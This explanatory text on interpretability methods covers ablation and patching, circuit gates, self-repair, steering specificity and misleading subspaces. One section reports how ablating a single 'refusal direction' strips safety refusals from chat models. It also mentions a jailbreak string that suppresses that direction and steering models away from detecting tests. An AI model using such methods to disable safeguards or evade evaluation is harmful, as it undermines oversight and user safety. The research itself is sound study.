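With unrestricted maps, the same intervention results can fit several explanations, just as the same behavior can. The diagonal of the table of swaps contains the network's ordinary outputs, and the theorem's last assumption is that the network and the algorithm agree there. Under the theorem, some map then makes them agree in all the other cells too, so filling in those cells adds no evidence beyond the network's behavior.

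The problem is much narrower when the site is fixed. One well-chosen swap can distinguish the eight hypotheses about what the adding network's site carries, because each predicts a different output. Rotations allow more freedom than a fixed site but less than an arbitrary map. The researcher can search among them, but the search can fail, as it did for the algorithm that stores the first picture. How much an intervention rules out depends on an assumption about how networks store information. A high IIA can't justify that assumption, since a map that is too flexible would also produce a high IIA.

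Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, early accounts required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's. "Triviality arguments" then convinced many that this requirement was too easy to satisfy.

Interventions also often let researchers test further when two explanations fit the same results. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that, in every swap, behaved as if it represented whether one word implies the other. The results would have been the same if the subspace held the two words themselves and later layers worked out the relation. So they searched inside the subspace with a second rotation and could swap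 the identity of a single word with 98% accuracy, which meant the subspace held the words. In the network for the puzzle, the same kind of search scored only 51%, which suggests that this network did store whether the first pair matched.

When two mechanisms produce the same output on every input, behavioral testing cannot tell them apart, but further interventions might. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a claim of causal abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions behind it, and the full set would identify an entire causal model. Researchers already have such a model of a neural network at the level of neurons, because they know every weight. They still have to decide which simpler description to accept. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though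 not a very useful one.

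## What do ablation and patching show about necessity and sufficiency?

Even when several explanations of a circuit fit the evidence, an intervention may still show whether the network needs a component for some behavior, or whether that component is enough to bring the behavior about. Heimersheim and Nanda match these two questions to the two directions of patching. Both directions use a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't:

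- Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run. If the behavior breaks, the clean activations were necessary to maintain it.
- Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run. If the behavior returns, the clean activations were sufficient to restore it.

Ablation resembles noising because both remove something from an ordinary run to see what stops working. In causal tracing, a form of denoising, Meng and colleagues garbled the subject of a sentence and then restored single internal states.

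It would be convenient if both directions picked out the same components, but often they don't.

### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose that components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. If C works like an AND gate, the network shows the behavior only when A and B both have clean activations. If C works like an OR gate, one clean activation is enough, even if the other is corrupted.

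| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with A and B both clean (the top row) and corrupts one of them. In the AND gate, corrupting either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so we find both. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1 because the other component is still clean, so we miss both.

Denoising starts with A and B both at 0 and restores one component. In the AND gate, restoring only A or only B leaves the output at 0, so denoising misses both. In the OR gate, restoring either one brings the output back to 1. Patching C itself works in every case.

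| | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | finds A, B and C | finds only C |
| Denoising | finds only C | finds A, B and C |

Corrupting A in a clean run and restoring B in a corrupted run both leave A at 0 and B at 1. Likewise, corrupting B in a clean run and restoring A in a corrupted run both leave A at 1 and B at 0. The two methods differ only in whether we compare the result with the clean run or the corrupted run. In the OR gate, "A is not necessary" and "B is sufficient" therefore describe the same output.

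Ablation and patching can show only that a component is necessary when the rest of the network is clean, or sufficient when the rest is corrupted. A component that is sufficient in this sense still needs the rest of the network to turn its activation into an output.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND gates occur in transformers when one attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates when several heads do the same job in parallel.

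### Additive gates

Often each component contributes something of its own, so that losing one weakens the behavior without ending it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an ADDER gate. They built a tiny transformer in which two attention heads each output a constant and a third component combines them. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the three gates are

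AND: max(0, x − 1)

OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

ADDER: max(0, x)

Each head outputs 1, except that in the ADDER gate the second head outputs 1.5. The results are:

| Heads still active | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| only the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only the second | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ADDER gate, noising the first head lowers the output from 2.5 to 1.5, and denoising it raises the output from 0 to 1, so the head gets a score of 1 either way. Both methods therefore recover ADDER gates completely. Noising also fully recovers AND gates, and denoising fully recovers OR gates.

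Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort the connections in a network. They search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the two lists:

| Effect of noising the first head | Effect of denoising it | Type of gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | AND |
| 0 | 1 | OR |
| 1 | 1 | ADDER |

The procedure was applied to GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the sentences about Mary and John, and its labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two changed it much more. For OR gates, removing one made little difference, but this is weak support because a connection is labeled OR only if noising had already missed it.

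The labels also fit what Wang and colleagues had learned about the heads. AND gates mostly combined heads with different jobs. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that copy the previous token. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same job.

The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some additive connections appear only on the noising list and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number in both searches, which worked acceptably in their tests.

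OR gates also help explain why searches for circuits return different results. Many automated searches use noising and remove components one at a time. In an OR gate, the search can remove A without any effect. The output then depends on B, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A. Chen and colleagues ran several search methods 30 times each with different random seeds. In one comparison, with circuits of 5,000 connections, the circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 510 more connections than the circuits found by the combined procedure did.

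However, the combined procedure produced circuits that matched the model's ordinary behavior no better overall than those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues describe its value as mainly theoretical. A circuit with only one branch of each OR gate reproduces the behavior, so checking its output can't reveal the missing branches.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show how denoising can mislead. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps:

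1. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize".

The corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words are all necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. If we restore just the head's output, the neuron receives "Nobel" together with a random word, and this has no effect. If we restore the neuron's output, the model answers "Prize", even though both words in the prompt are random.

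This works because the neuron's restored value comes from a clean run, where the head and both words had already contributed to it. So a successful denoising patch may show only that the information passes through a component, not where the network computed it. Restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer would also bring back the answer, without showing where the computation happened.

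The result changes if we corrupt only one word, as in "Table Peace". "Peace" is now the same in both prompts, so restoring the head's output gives the neuron all the inputs required to activate it. The head is now sufficient, though it was insufficient under the first corruption and the network hasn't changed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploring a circuit, partly because denoising otherwise misses so much of it.

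### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can react to a noised or ablated component in ways that hide its importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name into the answer, other heads that had been contributing little began to copy it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of a layer's importance:

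- The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, which a researcher can estimate from an ordinary run.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when the researcher ablates the layer and lets all later layers react.

Ablating a layer might also damage later layers that rely on it, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. "The Hydra Effect" found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In some examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer increase its contribution. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. These reactions were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

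Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When we ablate it, later layers restore 70% of that, or 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. Another layer adds just 0.8, but nothing compensates for its loss, so ablating it lowers the logit by the full 0.8. Ablation would therefore rank the second layer above the first, although it contributes less than half as much.

The same loss of 0.6 can also come from two different mechanisms. In one, a backup adds nothing in the intact network but adds 1.4 when the main layer is gone. In the other, a suppressor subtracts 1.4 in the intact network because the main layer is adding 2.0, and stops when the main layer is gone. We can tell them apart with further ablations:

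| What we ablate | Combined contribution with a backup | Combined contribution with a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| the main layer | 1.4 | 0 |
| the backup or suppressor | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The 0.6 is a fair measure of what the main layer achieves in the intact network if there is a suppressor, but an underestimate if there is a backup, because the main layer then supplies the entire 2.0.

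In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, including Pythia and GPT-2, in many cases over a million tokens. Self-repair was common in later layers, but the share of the loss it made up for varied between heads and, for the same head, from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

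They also found that part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Just before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S, which grows with the length of the vector. This step is called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller scale, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

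Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it lowers the LayerNorm scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. Ablation then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this a rough figure.

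A few neurons accounted for some of the rest. They had been counteracting a head, and often did so less once it was ablated. Which neurons did this varied from prompt to prompt.

It isn't clear why models repair themselves in this way. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but DeepMind's Chinchilla model repairs itself too and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that a later head does it only if the residual stream shows it hasn't been done. In support, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on other text even without ablation. But some common types of head don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states that no input produces.

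Ablation is still useful for finding circuits, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Ablating those few tends to have a visible effect, even if it understates their importance. But if ablating a component changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that the intact network doesn't use it.

### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces these problems to the theory of causation behind most interventions. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither rock. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the same thing happens in the OR gate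 when both inputs are active.

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. This is called preemption, and Mueller classifies backup heads as an example. Because backups compensate only partly, researchers can usually detect the main head by ablating it, then search for components that become important while it is ablated. With overdetermination, no single ablation shows them where to start, so they would have to test combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10^43 possible combinations.

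Denoising avoids much of this search because it tests whether each component is sufficient by itself. Mueller generalizes the idea and recommends raising a component's activation when it is inactive, as well as removing it when it is active.

How often this problem arises is uncertain. Mueller knew of no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that the effects of causes in a network usually add up, which makes each cause detectable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small could be such cases, but backup components would produce much the same pattern.

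Another problem is that causes don't always form chains. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since the hiker would have survived without it.

Head A might activate both head B, which adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a neuron that subtracts 2. Ablating B lowers the logit by 2, but ablating A doesn't change it, because that switches off both B and the neuron. Mueller expects such cases to be the rule in networks, where there are usually many routes between two components. So researchers who show that A affects B and that B affects the output still have to test whether A affects the output. If it doesn't, A may still help explain how B works.

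### Does necessity need counterfactual evidence?

Joshi and colleagues use patching to illustrate how researchers claim too much. A researcher patches a set of components S, the output changes on average, and the researcher calls S "the mechanism" for the behavior. But other components might be able to produce the same change, and the behavior might survive without S. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching shows only that S is sufficient to shift the output. They argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input x₀, which belongs on the highest rung of Pearl's ladder:

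y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

The left side is the output the model would have produced on x₀ if S had been zero, and the right side is the output it did produce. They say this claim needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed.

Sufficiency doesn't imply necessity, as the OR gate shows. But a researcher can check the formula directly by running the network on x₀, running it again on x₀ with S set to zero, and comparing the outputs. As in the Eiffel Tower example, this works because a network has no hidden factors. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know a network's causal model "with complete certainty", down to its individual parameters. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random draws or compare logits, which don't depend on them.

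Ablating S on a single prompt provides evidence of necessity on that prompt. Part of the disagreement is about words. If a noising patch breaks a behavior, Joshi and colleagues call the patch sufficient to change the output, while Heimersheim and Nanda call the original activation necessary to maintain the behavior. Joshi and colleagues also describe testing in both directions as a practical step toward closing the gap.

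Averaging over prompts can hide the effects of ablation. If ablating S raises the logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is zero, even though S mattered every time. Rushing and Nanda found large differences between individual tokens, which suggests that this is a real risk. Researchers can avoid it by reporting the effect on each prompt.

The experimenter also has to specify what stays fixed. In the example with a backup, ablating the main layer causes a drop of 0.6 if the backup can react, and 2.0 if we hold the backup at its original value. We can compute both numbers exactly for the same prompt. The first measures how much worse the model would have done without the layer, and the second how much the layer contributed to this answer. If a backup compensated fully, the main layer would count as unnecessary under the formula, although it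 had produced the answer, just as Suzy's rock breaks the bottle when Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

Showing that S is the only mechanism is harder, because researchers would have to rule out every other set of components that could produce the behavior. Tests on S alone cannot do this.

### Prompts, replacement values and metrics

The result of a behavioral test depends on the prompts and on how the researcher scores the answers. Conclusions about necessity and sufficiency depend on these and on the value that replaces the original activation.

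Patching can't detect a component's use of information that the original and corrupted prompts share, so the choice of corrupted prompt can change whether the component looks necessary. For example, in a prompt where John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, a component might register only that some name repeats. If the corrupted prompt has Mary give the drink, a name still repeats, so the component looks unnecessary. If Alice gives the drink instead, no name repeats, and noising the same component may break the behavior.

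The choice of replacement value can even reverse the direction of an effect. Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the right answer's logit, although the head had been adding to it. Removing the head's output shortened the residual stream, so layer normalization divided by a smaller scale and amplified the other components' contributions. They also tested another head in that layer on the tokens where it mattered most. The scale shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's activations with activations from other text, in 99% when they used its average activation, and in 100% when they used zero.

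The choice of metric can make one type of gate look like another. In the ADDER gate, two heads add 1 and 1.5 to the logit of the right answer. Suppose we score only whether the model prefers this answer to a wrong one. If the wrong answer has a logit of 0.5, either head alone is enough, and the circuit looks like an OR gate. If the wrong answer has a logit of 2, the model needs both heads, and the circuit looks like an AND gate. The logit difference would show that each head's contribution is the same in both cases.

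A finding of necessity or sufficiency also applies only to the weights the researcher tested. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and repeatedly searched for the connections that mattered for a task. The important connections shifted during training, especially those of attention heads, even on tasks the models could already do. Some of this may be noise, because their search method can find different connections between runs. But if the shift is real, a model can keep giving the right answers while the components it needs to produce them change, and a behavioral test on that task would not detect the change.

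## How specific is an effect to the internal state that was changed?

A component can be necessary for one behavior and for many others. If a researcher ablates an entire early layer and the model stops refusing harmful requests, we learn little about refusal, because the model has probably also stopped writing sensible English. We learn about refusal in particular only if the intervention's effect is specific to the state the researcher changed.

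People usually claim specificity as the first advantage of interventions over prompts. Rewording a prompt changes the activations at nearly every site, but an intervention can change the activations along one direction at one layer and keep the prompt the same.

The change still spreads to later parts of the network. Researchers can limit this with path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as letting the patch reach only one chosen later component. Ordinary steering has no such limit, so researchers have to check what else it changed.

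### What would show specificity?

Four results would support the claim that an effect is specific:

- The effect grows steadily with the strength of the intervention. If a behavior appears only after a push so large that it garbles the output, it may be a symptom of damage.
- Unrelated abilities barely change.
- Control vectors, which have the same size but unrelated content, do much less.
- Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect to adding it.

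Adding any large vector to a network's activations disturbs the network, so these experiments need a control vector for comparison. Suppose that adding a "refusal" vector raises the share of harmless requests that a model refuses from 2% to 90%. If a random vector of the same length raises it to 3%, the vector's length can't explain the effect. If the random vector raises it to 60%, most of the effect may have nothing to do with what the refusal vector represents.

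A random vector is an easy control to beat, however. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so a random vector moves the activation along the refusal direction only about 1/64 as far as a refusal vector of the same length. Models also dampen small pushes in some directions more than in others. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore used stricter controls as well:

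| Control vector | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Computed from the same examples with shuffled labels | Any difference between such examples has the effect |
| Matched by how much it changes the output on unrelated text | Any push that disturbs the output this much has the effect |

Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The vectors learned from real examples had much larger effects than all three controls. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, rotation in a random plane did little or nothing in five of six models, and the sixth behaved erratically. Researchers who steer models away from suspecting that they are being tested also use control vectors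 to check whether the effect is specific to the direction they chose.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that they could remove to suppress refusal or add to cause it. They found it as follows:

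1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Record the residual stream at every layer, at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.
2. For each layer and token position, subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. Each difference is a candidate vector.
3. Test what each candidate does on 32 more instructions of each kind, both when ablated and when added.
4. Discard candidates that fail to cause refusal when added, or that noticeably change the model's predictions on harmless instructions when ablated. Also discard those from the last fifth of the layers, which might only block the words that refusals begin with.
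5. Of the remaining candidates, keep the one whose ablation reduces refusal the most.

To ablate the direction, they removed each activation's component along it, at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the chosen vector rescaled to length 1. To cause refusal, they added the original vector at a single layer.

The results meet several of the standards. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of harmful requests before ablation and 1% after, and the share of its replies that a separate safety model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Subtracting the vector had almost the same effect as ablating it. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful."

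Most unrelated abilities survived ablation. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%, and its score on school math problems went from 91.2% to 90.8%. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the altered model suggested reasons for the secrecy.

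Specificity also depends on how the researcher removes a direction. On harmless replies that Llama-3 8B itself had written, its prediction loss was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Activations on harmless prompts have only a small component along the refusal direction, so ablation changes them little. Subtraction shifts them by the same amount whether or not the component is there, which pushes them to unusual values.

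Arditi and colleagues selected the vector partly because it caused little change on harmless prompts, so their results show that a fairly specific direction exists, but not that steering vectors are typically this specific. They describe the paper as an existence proof.

They also found that a nonsensical string of text that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas random strings of the same length did not. This was only one string and one model, but it suggests that the model uses the direction even when nobody alters its activations.

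### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named the vector the "refusal direction" for its effect, but warned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Later work supports their caution. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. A jailbroken model might therefore still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can control refusal.

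In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and questions beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering with any of them had almost the same effect. Stronger steering produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. At the highest strength reported for Gemma 9B, the model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Steering vectors built from random features had much weaker effects, which didn't grow steadily with strength.

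So the effect was specific to refusing but not to any particular reason for refusing, though the reason did affect the wording. For example, a direction computed from questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human.

Ablation gave a different picture. Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions, and one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompts, and counted how many previously refused prompts the model then answered:

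| Model | Least effective single direction | Most effective single direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |

Many directions can therefore each cause refusal on their own, but removing one usually leaves most refusals in place. The success of the mixed direction suggests that different kinds of refusal share a component, which a direction learned from one kind captures only partly.

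### The maze and the cheese

The other classic case is a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied this choice without examining the network's internals. They predicted it with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, such as the number of steps to the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been 71.4% accurate.

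About halfway through, the network computes 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely move changed at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

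For a control, they replaced 11 randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in the probabilities of moves across whole mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese changed the effect of replacement only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing random ones even when the cheese stayed in the same place, so they seem to carry other information too. The result was weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese, and they suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on moves.

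They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. For example, a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to reach.

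Steering vectors did worse on tests of dose and sign. Mini and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations on a maze without cheese from those on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network seek the cheese much less, often as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Changing the strength of either vector made no appreciable difference. Perhaps the cheese vector mostly encodes the presence of cheese at a certain spot, so adding it gives the later layers no new information. This would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

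### Does the network want the cheese?

The experiments by Mini and colleagues support the claim that these channels carry the cheese's location to later layers, which use it to choose a path. A behavioral test would not show this, since a network without such channels could have made the same moves. Mini and colleagues also describe the channels as representing a goal, which is a stronger claim, because a location can guide a path without being the network's goal. The edited network sometimes did not head for the edited location, just as the original sometimes did not head for the cheese, so something else determines whether the location affects the path.

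To say that the network wants the cheese, we would also need to know what it counts as cheese and what it would give up to reach it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of question using only behavior. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then let them choose between pairs of objects that included new shapes and colors. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs not used to fit the scores. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. An agent that seems to want a red cross may therefore be drawn to crosses in general. Moving the cheese can't show which of its features attract the cheese network, because the cheese always looks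 the same.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Arditi and colleagues checked mainly academic knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked more widely. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to increase harmful answers or reduce hallucination or bias. They then measured every other behavior on a set of 17 datasets, and summarized the unwanted changes as

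entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If three scores don't change and a fourth changes by 10 points, the entanglement is √(100/4) = 5 points.

Reasoning was largely stable, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviors such as sycophancy changed most, along with judgments on moral and political questions. Steering models to answer harmful requests made them more sycophantic. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Testing only reasoning would have made the steering look specific.

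Raj found a similar problem after setting a limit on the damage. For each behavior, Raj chose the strength that changed it most while keeping losses on three ability benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested the same setting on new questions. The intervention still worked and stayed within the limit in 37.5% of cases at the 1-point limit, 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures may be noise, since Raj required even the worst loss in the confidence interval to stay within the limit. But settings that passed could damage abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

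A vector can have side effects even if it changes only one internal state, because later layers may use that state for many purposes. The drop on TruthfulQA may be an example, if the same state makes a model decline harmful requests and dispute conspiracy theories. To check whether a vector instead mixes several concepts, researchers could change the same behavior by prompting and see whether the same side effects appear.

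Steering can also fail to have its intended effect. Raj cites earlier work showing that a vector's effects vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several intervention methods with asking for a topic in the prompt, using four models and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The interventions worked for some features and models but not others, and often made the text less coherent than prompting did. Although a prompt changes far more of the network's activations, it can change the model's writing more selectively.

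### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Patching has a specificity problem of its own. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of a component also depends on the state of everything around it. Let Y be the score, such as the logit difference. Then

noising effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with the component corrupted)

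denoising effect = Y(corrupted run with the component clean) − Y(corrupted run)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is 0 if the component's contribution simply adds to everything else, as in an ADDER gate. It is 1 if the component feeds into an AND gate and −1 if it feeds into an OR gate.

In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, one head that copies the correct name had a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294. The interaction was −2.281. Both effects are measured correctly, but the head ranks first by denoising alone and twelfth by noising alone.

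The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. It is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses the component, and a measure of how sharply the later layers curve. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Similar prompts aren't always better, though. Swapping the names hid some heads that the researchers already knew were in the circuit, because both prompts still contained a repeated name.

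Interactions between groups of heads can even reverse an effect. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated too. The effect of those 118 heads therefore can't be given as a single number.

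## When does an intervention give the right answer by the wrong route?

Suppose a researcher predicts that swapping a model's activations along one direction will change its answer from "he" to "she". The answer changes, unrelated behavior stays the same, and a swap along a random direction has no effect. The researcher could still be wrong about how the model chooses pronouns, because the altered state may have triggered a calculation that the network never performs on real inputs but that happens to give the predicted answer.

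### A direction made of two useless ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. The patch can work only if the base and source activations differ along that direction, and only if a change along it can affect the output. A direction that the network really uses meets both conditions. But a direction can also meet them by combining two others:

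- a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ between prompts but which has no effect on anything downstream
- a dormant direction, which could affect the output, but along which the activations are the same on all ordinary inputs

Here is a version of their example with two neurons. A network receives a number x and should output the same number. It passes x straight to the output and also feeds a layer with two neurons:

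n1 = x

n2 = 0

output = x + 0·n1 + 2·n2

The first neuron is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the layer contributes nothing. We run the network on a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, which gives activations of (1, 0) and (5, 0). Then we patch along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71):

1. The activation along v is 0.71 in the base run and 3.54 in the source run, a difference of 2.83.
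2. Adding 2.83·v to the base activations gives (1 + 2, 0 + 2) = (3, 2).
3. The output is 1 + 0·3 + 2·2 = 5.

This is what we would expect if v carried the value of x. Other patches at the same layer do nothing:

| What we patch | Activations after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | (5, 0) | 1 |
| n2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| the direction v | (3, 2) | 5 |

The patch along v works because it turns half of the difference in n1 into a change in n2, which is zero on every input when the network is not patched.

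Real networks have many disconnected directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP takes part in that communication.

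### Testing for the effect in GPT-2

They looked for an example in the task about Mary and John. GPT-2 small does this task partly by using whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had found that some attention heads pass this information to later heads, and that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads, contributes little.

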